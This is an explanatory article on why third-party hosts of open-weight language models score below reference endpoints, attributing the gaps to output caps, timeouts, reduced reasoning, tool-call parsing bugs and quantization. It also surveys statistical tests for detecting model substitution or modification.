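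In September, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in the Intelligence Index, its ranking of models, to 40% "to prevent gaming", and in October it raised the weight to 60%. The accuracy index still draws all its questions from public datasets.

Hosts have less to gain from cheating on the accuracy index than model developers have from cheating on a ranking of models. A developer can always gain by scoring higher, but a host that matches the reference already has the best result the index is meant to measure. Many hosts reach that level. The published scores show no obvious sign of cheating, but a successful cheat would look the same as a healthy endpoint.

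A small set of secret questions would help to expose a host that treats the public questions differently. If an endpoint matched the reference on the public questions but did much worse on the secret ones, its host would need to explain the difference. Writing such a set is easier here than for a ranking of models, because the reference is tested on the same questions, so an unusually hard or easy set affects both scores. Artificial Analysis could also keep the public questions so that outsiders could still repeat its measurements.

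## Why some endpoints score below the reference

Most of the faults Artificial Analysis found behind the 24 low results are in the software and limits around the model, not in its weights. Some endpoints cut off a response before it reaches an answer, some make the model reason less, and some damage its tool calls. The table gives raw scores by fault. The gpt-oss-120b figures are from the August launch and the rest are from November.

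| Model | Fault | Test | Endpoint | Reference | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Output cap of 16,384 tokens | HLE-250 | 7.6% | 63.6% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3 | Repetitive loops | HLE-250 | 19.6% | 63.6% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 | Output cap of 32,000 tokens | HLE-250 | 24.8% | 63.6% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Output caps of about 32,000 tokens | HLE-250 | 22.3%, 28.5% | 55.4% | 40%, 51% |
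| GLM-5.3 Flash | About 30% less reasoning | HLE-250 | 48.4%, 48.6% | 55.4% | 87%, 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Tool-call handling | BFCL-500 | 22% | 37% | 59% |
| Muse Spark Open | Text returned as numbers | BFCL-500 | 49.9%, 50.7% | 59.1% | 84%, 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | Three different tool-call faults | BFCL-500 | 50.7% to 51.9% | 57.3% | 88% to 91% |

### Output caps

An engine with an output cap stops after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. A reasoning model writes its answer last, so if it reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer gets no answer. The model's input normally doesn't include the cap, so the model can't shorten its reasoning to fit.

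GLM-5.3 can generate up to 128,000 tokens in one response, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A cap of 16,384 tokens allows about an eighth of that. If the caps explain the whole loss on the two capped GLM-5.3 endpoints, their scores imply that about 12% of the model's correct answers to these questions fit within 16,384 tokens and about 60% need more than 32,000.

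Some of the responses lost to the cap would have been correct if the model had been able to finish them. On the two capped GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints, about half of the HLE-250 responses reach the limit before giving an answer. The better of the two endpoints scores 26.9 points below the reference, so if exactly half of its responses hit the cap, the model would have got more than half of those right with a high enough limit.

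Artificial Analysis already requests the longest output that each endpoint supports, so customers can't solve the problem by requesting more tokens. They can usually detect it, though, because most APIs return a field that shows whether a response finished or reached the output limit. A program that ignores this field may treat half-finished reasoning as the answer.

A tester can cause the same failure by accident. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, a page describing a compressed version of GLM-5.2, warns that a common evaluation program stops responses at 256 tokens by default, which ruins the model's scores.

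### Timeouts, broken streams and loops

A fixed time limit on requests also limits output, by an amount that depends on the endpoint's speed. Under a ten-minute limit, an endpoint that generates 50 tokens per second can produce 30,000 tokens. If heavy traffic halves its speed, it can produce only 15,000. The same question could succeed at night and fail in the afternoon, and a customer who looked only at the published output limit would not know why.

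Some streams also end before the model finishes. A streaming connection has to stay open for the whole response, and any machine between the engine and the customer can close it too early. The customer then gets part of the reasoning and no answer. Turning streaming off may help if the fault is in the streaming code, but not if the host also limits how long a request can last.

Both faults remove the longest responses, so they lower scores most on HLE-250. A slow endpoint doesn't necessarily have either fault. DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint is by far the slowest for that model on Artificial Analysis' late-November page and still scores 98%.

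On one GLM-5.3 endpoint, most HLE-250 responses repeat the same text until they reach the output limit. A language model bases each token on the text so far, so once a passage has appeared several times, another repetition becomes more likely. The endpoint scores 19.6%, much like the result of a severe output cap, but raising the limit would mostly produce more repetition instead of letting the model finish its answers.

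The reference uses the same model and answers 63.6% of the questions correctly, so GLM-5.3's behavior on hard problems does not fully explain the looping. Possible causes include a wrong sampling setting, a bug in the key-value cache, and heavy quantization.

### Less reasoning at the same setting

Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints produce about 30% fewer reasoning tokens per HLE-250 response than the reference, although Artificial Analysis requested the same settings and found no truncation. Their accuracy is about an eighth lower than the reference's. This is a much smaller drop than on the capped endpoints because the model still reaches an answer, though it may check less of its work or try fewer approaches.

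A lower reasoning effort is harder to notice than a token cap because every response looks complete. Both lower the average number of tokens, so the lengths of individual responses are more useful for telling them apart. A cap makes many responses stop at the same length, whereas a lower reasoning effort makes responses shorter in general and lets them end normally.

The most obvious possible cause is the effort setting. GLM-5.3 has low, high and max levels. If a host's software translated "max" into "high", or dropped the setting and used a default, the model would reason less than the customer had asked. Azure's gpt-oss-120b servers had this kind of fault in August 2025. A hidden instruction to keep responses short could have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis has not published evidence that shows which explanation applies to the two Flash endpoints.

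A customer could check this by sending the same questions at each level. If "high" and "max" produced responses of about the same length on one endpoint but not on another, the first endpoint would probably be handling both levels the same way.

When it launched the index, Artificial Analysis reported that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested reasoning level. The lowest-scoring endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 generated about half as many output tokens as their references, though output caps were at least partly responsible for GLM-5.2's lower count.

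### Tool-call faults

Suppose an airline has a tool that moves a booking to another date. It takes a booking ID as text, a date as an object (a group of named values), and a number of seats. This table shows a correct set of arguments and what the observed faults would do to it:

| Result | Arguments that the airline's program receives |
|---|---|
| Correct | `{"booking_id": "48213", "date": {"day": 9, "month": 5}, "seats": 2}` |
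| Text returned as a number | `{"booking_id": 48213, "date": {"day": 9, "month": 5}, "seats": 2}` |
| Object returned as text | `{"booking_id": "48213", "date": "{\"day\": 9, \"month\": 5}", "seats": 2}` |
| Corrupted name | `{"booking_idd": "48213", "date": {"day": 9, "month": 5}, "seats": 2}` |
| Dropped argument | `{"booking_id": "48213", "date": {"day": 9, "month": 5}}` |

The two faulty Muse Spark Open endpoints make the error in the second row. Some models write arguments as plain text between markers, without quotation marks, so the text "48213" and the number 48213 look identical in the output. The parser has to check the tool's description to tell which one the customer wants. A parser that uses only the characters will turn every all-digit ID into a number.

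Objects cause the opposite problem. One GLM-5.3 endpoint and two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints return them as text. The text still contains the day and month, but a program that tries to read the month gets a single string instead of an object.

Another GLM-5.3 endpoint corrupts parameter names, so the receiving program doesn't recognise them. A third forces the arguments into the order listed in the tool's description and drops some. Most programs accept arguments in any order, so the dropped arguments probably cause the failures. The endpoint may drop them because its engine allows the model to write arguments only in the listed order. For example, if the booking ID is listed before the date and the model writes the date first, it can't go back and add the booking ID.

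These faults are especially damaging in multi-turn tasks. If the parser converts a booking ID to a number and the tool rejects it, the model receives an error message. The model can resend the correct ID, but the parser will convert it again, and later steps that depend on the booking will also fail.

The Muse Spark Open endpoints score 8.4 and 9.2 points below the reference on BFCL-500, equivalent to 42 and 46 of the 500 tasks. The three GLM-5.3 endpoints lose the equivalent of 27 to 33 tasks. Because a type error affects every argument of a certain kind, these totals depend heavily on how many BFCL tasks contain such arguments. On an endpoint that keeps 84% of the reference's accuracy, almost every call could fail for an airline whose tools all take IDs that look like numbers, while a company whose tools take only ordinary words might see no failures.

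A customer can correct some faults with a few lines of code that turn a number back into text or unpack an object from a string. Converting a number back into text is unreliable for IDs that begin with zeros, and no conversion can restore an argument that the endpoint dropped.

In August the worst gpt-oss-120b endpoints lost 15 points on BFCL-500, equivalent to 75 tasks. Artificial Analysis attributed this to differences in how providers parse and format tool calls. The faults in November were milder, but the August result shows that a host can start with the official weights and still lose two-fifths of the model's measured tool-calling ability.

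### The endpoint without a visible cause

One endpoint scores below its reference on HLE-250 and AA-LCR-25, even though Artificial Analysis observed neither truncated output nor reduced reasoning. Both tests require the model to work with a lot of text, either its own reasoning or the documents it receives. The model relies on its key-value cache to refer back to earlier text, so a cache with too little precision could lower both scores. A bug in the code that processes long inputs could have the same effect. The endpoint could also have two separate problems, one that affects reasoning and one that silently discards part of the documents.

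Heavily quantized weights are another possible cause of low scores. Artificial Analysis lists quantization as a reason an endpoint might fail HLE-250, and customers often suspect it first when a hosted model does badly. The index provides some evidence on whether that suspicion is reasonable.

### How 8-bit and 4-bit numbers work

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest one that a smaller format can represent. In formats with evenly spaced values, the step between neighbours is the range of the numbers divided by 2ᵇ − 1, where b is the number of bits (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*). Eight bits divide the range into 255 steps, and four bits divide it into only 15.

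FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, which place their values closer together near zero. The usual FP4 format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. An engine therefore also stores a scale, and multiplies the FP4 values by it to recover approximate weights. In this example, the largest weight is 0.60, so a scale of 0.1 maps it to 6, the largest FP4 value. For simplicity, the FP8 row uses the same scale.

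| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Divided by 0.1 | 6 | 2.4 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Restored from FP8 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.069 |
| Restored from FP4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

The largest error is 0.01 with FP8 and 0.04 with FP4. Each result inside the model combines thousands of weights, so these errors partly cancel.

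If a weight of 12 shared a scale with these four, the scale would have to be 2. The weight of 0.60 would become 1.0, and the other three would become zero. FP4 formats avoid most of this error by giving each small block of weights its own scale, so a large value affects only the weights in its block. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 weights, half the size of those in MXFP4.

The scales take up space too. Umans AI's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, a post from a company that hosts models, puts the total at about 4.5 bits per weight, so FP8 weights take up about 1.8 times as much space as NVFP4 weights. A "4-bit model" usually keeps some parts at higher precision. In the published NVFP4 version of GLM-5.2, only the weights inside the experts are 4-bit.

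Hosts can also quantize the activations, the intermediate results that the engine multiplies by the weights. Recent Nvidia chips can then do the multiplication in 4 bits, which is faster than unpacking the weights first. Customers can't tell from an endpoint's "FP4" label whether the host has quantized the activations.

Lower precision attracts interest because it saves money. On Nvidia's B200 chip, too, a token costs less than half as much at FP4 as at FP8, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · B200 · Precision comparison*.

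### Results for 4-bit endpoints

Three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints serve FP4 weights and score from 97.2 to 104.2, all statistically in line with the FP8 reference. One Muse Spark Open endpoint also serves FP4 weights and scores between 99.5 and 99.9 against a 16-bit reference, so it retains the model's measured accuracy after a much larger reduction in precision.

Artificial Analysis concluded that FP4 serving "holds up" for GLM-5.3. Six of the 28 endpoints on its late-November page are labeled FP4, and they come from Crusoe, LithosAI, Nebius and Supernova. Supernova's standard and fast versions both score 99%.

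The three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints are more informative together than separately. Their mean score must be between 99.5 and 101.9, whatever the middle score is. Assuming average noise, and including the noise in their shared reference, the 95% interval for that mean is about ±3.5 points. These results are compatible with a typical loss of 2% or 3% from FP4, but hard to reconcile with one of 10%.

Quantizing the experts to 4 bits also can't explain the low gpt-oss-120b scores, because they are already 4-bit in the official weights. A host could still reduce the precision of the cache, the activations or the remaining layers.

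A 2025 comparison also favours the better FP4 services. OpenRouter tested hosts of DeepSeek 3.1 with Artificial Analysis and found that they performed similarly. DeepInfra was the only host using FP4, and OpenRouter called its results "quite competitive".

Not all hosts think NVFP4 is worth using. Umans AI reported speeds above 200 tokens per second for GLM-5.2 in NVFP4, but subtitled its post "fast, cheap, and not worth serving".

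### Studies of quantized reasoning models

Academic studies find larger accuracy losses from quantization than the index does, especially for small models and very low precision. Liu and colleagues tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ on mathematics, science and programming. Using 8 bits for both weights and activations preserved accuracy, and using 4 bits for the weights alone usually lowered it by about a point or less.

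Quantizing weights to 3 bits lowered accuracy much more than quantizing them to 4 bits. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, two 4-bit methods lowered average accuracy by 1.4 and 2.1 points, while their 3-bit versions lowered it by 16.6 and 10.7 points. Accuracy also fell up to four times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, so HLE-250 is a sensible place to look for damage.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSET*, tested NVFP4 for both weights and activations. They kept the cache at 16 bits and averaged eight runs of each test. These are their results on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a simple rounding method:

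| Model | 16-bit accuracy | NVFP4 accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 45.7% | 39.6% | 87% |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 57.4% | 52.4% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.4% | 62.5% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1% | 70.4% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.8% | 74.4% | 98% |

The average fell from 65.1% to 59.9%, a relative loss of 8%. The losses were smaller on a science test (57.3% to 54.3%) and a programming test (41.3% to 39.2%).

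Lee and colleagues found that some errors begin with a wrong digit or other symbol where the correct one should be almost certain. In one example, "three" was the correct next token and remained the most likely after quantization, but "four" had gained enough probability for the engine to choose it occasionally. The rest of the reasoning then used the wrong number. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer, a 1,000-token response would contain such an error about 1% of the time and a 30,000-token response about 26% of the time. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, but a loss too small to notice in short answers can still matter in long reasoning.

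Hosts may be able to recover some of the loss while still using 4-bit arithmetic. Lee and colleagues' method lowers the temperature where the next token should be nearly certain and raises it where the model has several reasonable ways to continue. This increased average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 59.9% to 62.5%, recovering half the loss.

Heavy quantization can also make a model reason for longer. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Mild quantization mostly preserved accuracy and reasoning length. On the smallest model, one 3-bit method reduced accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased the average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Quantizing weights, activations and cache to 4 bits gave 66.4% accuracy and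 an average of 8,000 tokens.

In many of the failures, the model found the correct answer and then abandoned it. Lotfi and colleagues checked some errors by hand and used GPT-5 to classify the rest. The model did this in 139 of 265 errors with the 3-bit method, compared with 19 of 72 at full precision. Quantization particularly affected points where the model was already uncertain, where it made the model use more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Making those words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy.

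Quantization tends to leave the length of a model's reasoning unchanged or increase it, so it is an unlikely explanation for the GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints that reason 30% less. These findings make it a more plausible explanation for the looping GLM-5.3 endpoint, whose precision would be worth checking.

An output cap could also mask the effect of quantization. If quantization makes a model use 23,400 tokens instead of 5,200, the model will hit a 16,384-token limit far more often, and someone who saw only the truncated responses might blame the cap alone. Comparing the endpoint's response lengths with the reference's would separate the two causes. About half of the responses on the capped GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints reach about 32,000 tokens. If half of the reference's responses are also longer than that, the cap is enough to explain the truncation, but if only a fifth are, something else has made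 the endpoint's responses longer.

### Why the index and the studies can both be right

The models in the index are much larger than those in the studies. GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open each have more than 750 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model lost much less than the smaller ones, and Lotfi and colleagues also found that larger models were more resilient.

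Results for a model of that size are closer to those of the index. FriendliAI's page compares GLM-5.2 in NVFP4 with a 16-bit version. The scores are identical on a difficult science test and differ by one problem out of 500 on a mathematics test. The largest loss is 2.2 points, or 29 of 1,319 questions, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The average loss across five tests is 0.9 points. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so these results are relevant to GLM-5.3, although its later training was different.

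A developer can also train a model to stay accurate at low precision. *ReQAT* (2026) describes a training method for reasoning models that use 4 bits for weights, activations and cache. With the same training budget, the method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. A model whose official weights are 4-bit may have been trained in a similar way, so its good results don't show that a host can safely compress a 16-bit model after training.

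A loss as large as the average in Lee and colleagues' mathematics test might not change the index's main verdict. If an endpoint lost 8% on HLE-250 and nothing on the other tests, its composite would fall by 2.7 points, less than the average margin of error.

Incomplete disclosure by providers also limits the evidence from the index. An endpoint without an FP4 label may still use FP4 for some of its weights, and two hosts with the same label may quantize different parts of the model with different methods. Customers can't inspect the weights through an API. The index is therefore evidence that a good host can serve these models at 4 bits without a large loss of accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about every endpoint with an FP4 label, and almost none about 3-bit weights or small models.

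### Trade-offs, limits and bugs

An endpoint may score below the reference because its provider knowingly gave up accuracy to save money or gain speed. It may also have a published restriction, such as an output limit, that customers can check before they buy. Or its software may not do what the provider intended. These causes can overlap, since a published output limit may also save the provider money, and they can produce the same score.

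When the cause of an endpoint's low score is known, Artificial Analysis publishes a note describing what it observed. The note is good evidence of the fault, but usually not of a motive. When it launched the index, Artificial Analysis wrote that providers make trade-offs and that "sometimes they simply ship bugs", but it didn't attribute every low result to one or the other.

The tool-call faults are the clearest bugs, because a provider saves nothing by turning a booking ID into a number or corrupting a parameter name, and its customers' calls fail. The reference for Muse Spark Open needed a fix to its tool-call parser, so the two faulty hosts may have used public software without that fix, though Artificial Analysis has not shown this.

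Some bugs come from the engine's developers. In a post about GLM-5.3 Flash, the software company Helix postponed a comparison of FP8 and FP4 because support for the model in vLLM and SGLang still had blocking bugs. The model combines two kinds of attention and has 288 experts in each of its expert layers, so an engine has to manage several kinds of stored information at once. A host that offered the model early could have had faulty results even if it ran the public software unmodified.

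An output cap is more likely to be a choice, since someone has to set a limit, such as 16,384 or 32,000 tokens, or leave a default in place. A cap may save money because long responses occupy memory that a host could use for other customers. But a host that charges by the token also loses revenue when it stops a response early, and an old default, set when responses were shorter, would produce the same score. If the host publishes the limit, customers have some warning, though they may not know that most of GLM-5.3's correct answers to hard questions are longer than the limit.

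Reduced reasoning is more ambiguous. A provider might lower the effort to serve more customers with the same hardware, or its software might lose the setting by mistake. The Azure case was a mistake, but outsiders couldn't know that until Microsoft explained its configuration. Timeouts can also be an oversight, where a provider sets a sensible limit to stop stuck requests but doesn't adjust it for models that reason for a long time.

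Providers normally quantize models deliberately, and a provider that puts "FP4" in an endpoint's name discloses it. Quantization can make a model less accurate, but the index has not detected a loss of accuracy for most of the FP4 endpoints with published results.

Repeated tests after a provider learns of a fault could give better evidence of intent. Microsoft, for instance, fixed Azure's effort setting within days of the published comparison. If a provider leaves a low output cap in place for months after seeing its effect, carelessness is a less convincing explanation, though the provider may still have a hardware limit it can't easily remove.

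## Other tests of whether an endpoint serves the model it names

An endpoint can score 100 on the index without running the model it names, because the index only counts correct answers. Since 2024, researchers have developed tests of whether an endpoint's outputs follow the same probability distribution as those of a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, this distribution gives the probability of every possible response, right or wrong.

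### Accuracy and identity

The GLM-5.3 endpoint that stops at 16,384 tokens keeps only 12% of the reference's accuracy on hard questions. A distribution test that used short prompts asking for single paragraphs could still pass it, because no output would be long enough to reach the cap.

If a host substituted a different model that scored the same on all three tests, the endpoint's composite would be 100, but comparing the wording of its responses would probably expose the substitution within a few dozen prompts.

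Serving a model with 4-bit weights can also change its outputs without lowering its accuracy, as the GLM-5.3 Flash results suggest. If the reference begins 60% of its proofs with "Let" and 40% with "Suppose", and the 4-bit copy uses each half the time, a large enough sample will show the difference, even though the copy's proofs may be just as good.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. In the main version, the tester asks the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model to continue 25 short snippets of Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten continuations per snippet from each. A program then compares pairs of continuations of the same snippet, counting the positions where their characters match.

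The test combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = similarity within the reference's texts + similarity within the endpoint's texts − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two texts from the reference match in 20 of 50 positions on average, two texts from the endpoint match in 22, and a reference text and an endpoint text match in 15. The distance before scaling is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15), or 12. If both sets of texts came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

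To test whether chance could explain the distance, the program can split all 500 texts into two random groups many times, recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than almost all the recalculated ones, the endpoint fails.

In simulations, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% for quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It detected most substitutions of one model for another every time, but detected substitutions between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

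Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, from nine providers, in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the official weights. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. The most expensive single audit cost $0.93. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

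Gao and colleagues criticised existing accuracy audits, including Artificial Analysis's, for mostly using short answers and always taking the model's top token. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which samples at normal temperatures and includes long reasoning and tool use. But summaries have no right answers to count, so a customer who wants to know whether an endpoint writes them the same way as the original model could use a two-sample test, which compares the two sets of outputs directly.

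### Comparing tokens and their probabilities

A tester with access to the model's internal scores can learn more from each response. In Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method, the tester requests text from the endpoint at temperature zero and runs it through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the tester compares the endpoint's token with the trusted copy's top token. If they match, the position's score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two tokens in the trusted copy's ranking, up to a maximum. The average over many tokens measures how far the endpoint has diverged from the trusted copy.

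Small rounding differences produce a few narrow gaps, while a fault produces more and larger ones. Synchronising the random seed let both sides also sample at normal temperatures, and more than 98% of tokens then matched when the endpoint was healthy. The method separated 4-bit weights from healthy setups almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

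In November 2025, the researchers used the temperature-zero version to test five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens for each. Groq's results were close to those of a 16-bit copy. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit, and its results were close to those of an 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Customers might never notice the difference, or might even prefer the older template.

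This test can make software that serves the right model look faulty. For one Qwen model, a Hugging Face program running the official weights diverged from vLLM by about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so the tester has to decide how much divergence is acceptable. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model, which takes little hardware for an 8-billion-parameter model but sixteen GB200 processors for Muse Spark Open.

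Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, turned divergence into a published score. They compare an endpoint's token probabilities with those of the developer's own API on 1,024 fixed prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, this is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

The result depends on which distribution comes first, so the symmetrised version combines both directions. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Q gives each 50%, the two directions come to 0.0201 and 0.0204, for a sum of about 0.041. The fidelity score is then:

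F = 100 × (1 − symmetrised KL ÷ Z)

The researchers calibrated the constant Z on separate data. They call an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95.

Token Arena covers 78 endpoints, 19 of which serve gpt-oss-120b. Thirteen of these had an average fidelity of 99.7, while the other six, which their providers labelled FP8, Turbo or Fast, averaged 92.1. Those six were also 9 points less accurate on the 2025 mathematics competition. The paper presents this as detecting undisclosed quantization, although customers had some warning from the labels.

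The explanation is also doubtful, since most of gpt-oss-120b's official weights are already 4-bit. Because OpenAI doesn't host the model, Gao, Wang and Yu used Cerebras' endpoint as the reference. That endpoint scored 87% on the accuracy index in August and 92% in November. Together AI's standard endpoint is in the high-fidelity group, yet Together AI scored only 77% on the index in August. The endpoints may have changed between the tests, or the faults may appear only with tools or long documents. Either way, a fidelity of 99.7 against another host is not evidence of full accuracy.

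### Different outputs with similar accuracy

Gao and colleagues compared their measure of the distance between two endpoints' outputs with the gap in the endpoints' accuracy on a set of programming problems. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both endpoints failed nearly every problem in different ways.

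More direct evidence comes from *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which Tencent's Zhuque Lab published in August. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash through DeepSeek's own API and six other services. In the first part, they sent 12 prompts 50 times each, asking the model to choose a digit with either equal or weighted odds. They then measured the KL divergence between the counts and the probabilities from DeepSeek's API, and subtracted the divergence that chance alone would produce.

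If the official model chose 3 with 60% probability and 8 with 40%, 50 requests should return about 30 threes and 20 eights. An endpoint that returned 45 threes and 5 eights would have a divergence of about 0.23. The six outside services had average divergences between 0.12 and 0.57 across the prompts, and all six failed the test. A second check of DeepSeek's own API scored almost zero.

All seven services then answered 198 difficult science questions. Their accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 74.7%, with overlapping confidence intervals. A customer who rejected every service that failed the digit test would have rejected all the alternatives to DeepSeek without measurably improving accuracy on these questions.

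The second part of Ventor-QTest checks for intermittent faults. Each service generates 20 sequences, and DeepSeek's API scores how surprising each of 500 tokens is relative to the expected level. Most sequences had small average scores, but a few from DigitalOcean and StreamLake had much larger ones.

DigitalOcean also did worst on Terminal-Bench, a test of long computer tasks, passing 37.1% compared with 53.9% for DeepSeek's API. It passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of the tasks and 13.6% of the longest quarter. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional large deviations may do more damage in long tasks. However, 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, so it may just have been slow. StreamLake had similar deviations and still passed 58.4% of the tasks.

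### Identifying a model from one-word answers

The tests so far can show that an endpoint differs from a reference, but they don't usually identify what it is running instead. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) used requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", each with an instruction to reply in one word. Models tend to give the same common answers, but each also has unusual ones that it repeats.

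Parikh first built profiles of 94 models by asking each up to 96 such questions eight times. A program then scores an endpoint's answers against every profile and picks the model with the highest total:

score = sum over answers of ln[(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, N is its number of recorded answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers the models gave between them, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model. Suppose V is 20, and one model gave "petrichor" for six of its eight answers while another gave it for none of its eight. The fractions are 6.1 ÷ 10 and 0.1 ÷ 10, so an answer of "petrichor" counts 61 to 1 in favour of the first model.

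From forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. In October 2026, Parikh applied it to 104 endpoints of 14 open-weights models on OpenRouter, making 36,918 calls for $7.20, or about 7 cents per endpoint. Parikh could not score eight of the endpoints. The other 96 covered 13 models, and 92 of them matched their advertised model.

One of the four mismatches was a clear substitution. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4 31B and usually identified itself as Gemma when asked. The billing supported this, because different models split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, OpenRouter billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as for Gemma, but 15, 40 and 21 for other Maverick endpoints. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token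 counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

A Kimi K2.5 endpoint looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other K2.5 endpoints when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the host was probably serving the right model without reasoning. The other two cases, one of which involves Mistral's own API, are unresolved.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with others for the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed significantly from their peers. Eighteen of these still matched the model they named, so a match doesn't guarantee the same service. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time.

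Text that a host adds before the customer's message can confuse all these tests. An ordinary system prompt lowered Parikh's identification rate by 6 to 16 points in most conditions. Parikh also cites *AgentProv*, a study in which Model Equality Testing rejected genuine models 67% of the time after a host had added a prompt. The one-word method is also limited to choosing among models it has profiled.

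### Checks by developers and routers

Developers and routers mostly test whether an endpoint works. OpenAI published an evaluation suite as well as the compatibility test for gpt-oss that Willison described in 2025. In Willison's *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac*, the mathematics part of the suite took about 3.5 hours on a laptop with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Both have been public for more than a year, but hosts don't have to run them, and five gpt-oss-120b endpoints still scored below the reference in November 2026.

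Moonshot's first vendor verifier, for Kimi K2, compared hosts with its own API on tool calling. EvalScope, an evaluation program with a version of the test, uses 2,000 prompts and checks whether each host calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot does. It summarises the agreement with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × prompts where both call a tool ÷ (Moonshot's calls + the host's calls)

If a host and Moonshot's API each call a tool on 1,000 prompts and they agree on 800, F1 is 0.8. F1 measures resemblance to Moonshot's API, not correctness, so a host would lose marks for a useful call that the API didn't make. Some early hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The test also checks whether the arguments have the right format.

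The verifier has also helped repair public software. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer found that Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls without a format error, while the first attempt with vLLM gave very different results. Moonshot AI extended the tool-calling test to a reasoning model in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

Moonshot replaced it in 2026 with the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the verifier checks these settings first. It then tests image handling, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and coding, though the coding test is not public. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot planned a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access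 to test models.

vLLM (2026) reported in July that selected partners began checking their Kimi K3 deployments before the weights came out. Ten of the 12 Kimi K3 endpoints in the index are in line with the reference. The early checks may have helped, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 did even better. Kimi K3's results alone are not enough to separate the effect of the checks from that of the model or its hosts.

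OpenRouter uses its tests to decide where to send customers' requests. In October 2025 it introduced Exacto, a hand-picked set of endpoints with good tool calling, but warned customers not to treat the selection as a judgment of overall quality. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) announced an automatic version in March that reassesses providers about every five minutes and now applies by default to every request that includes tools.

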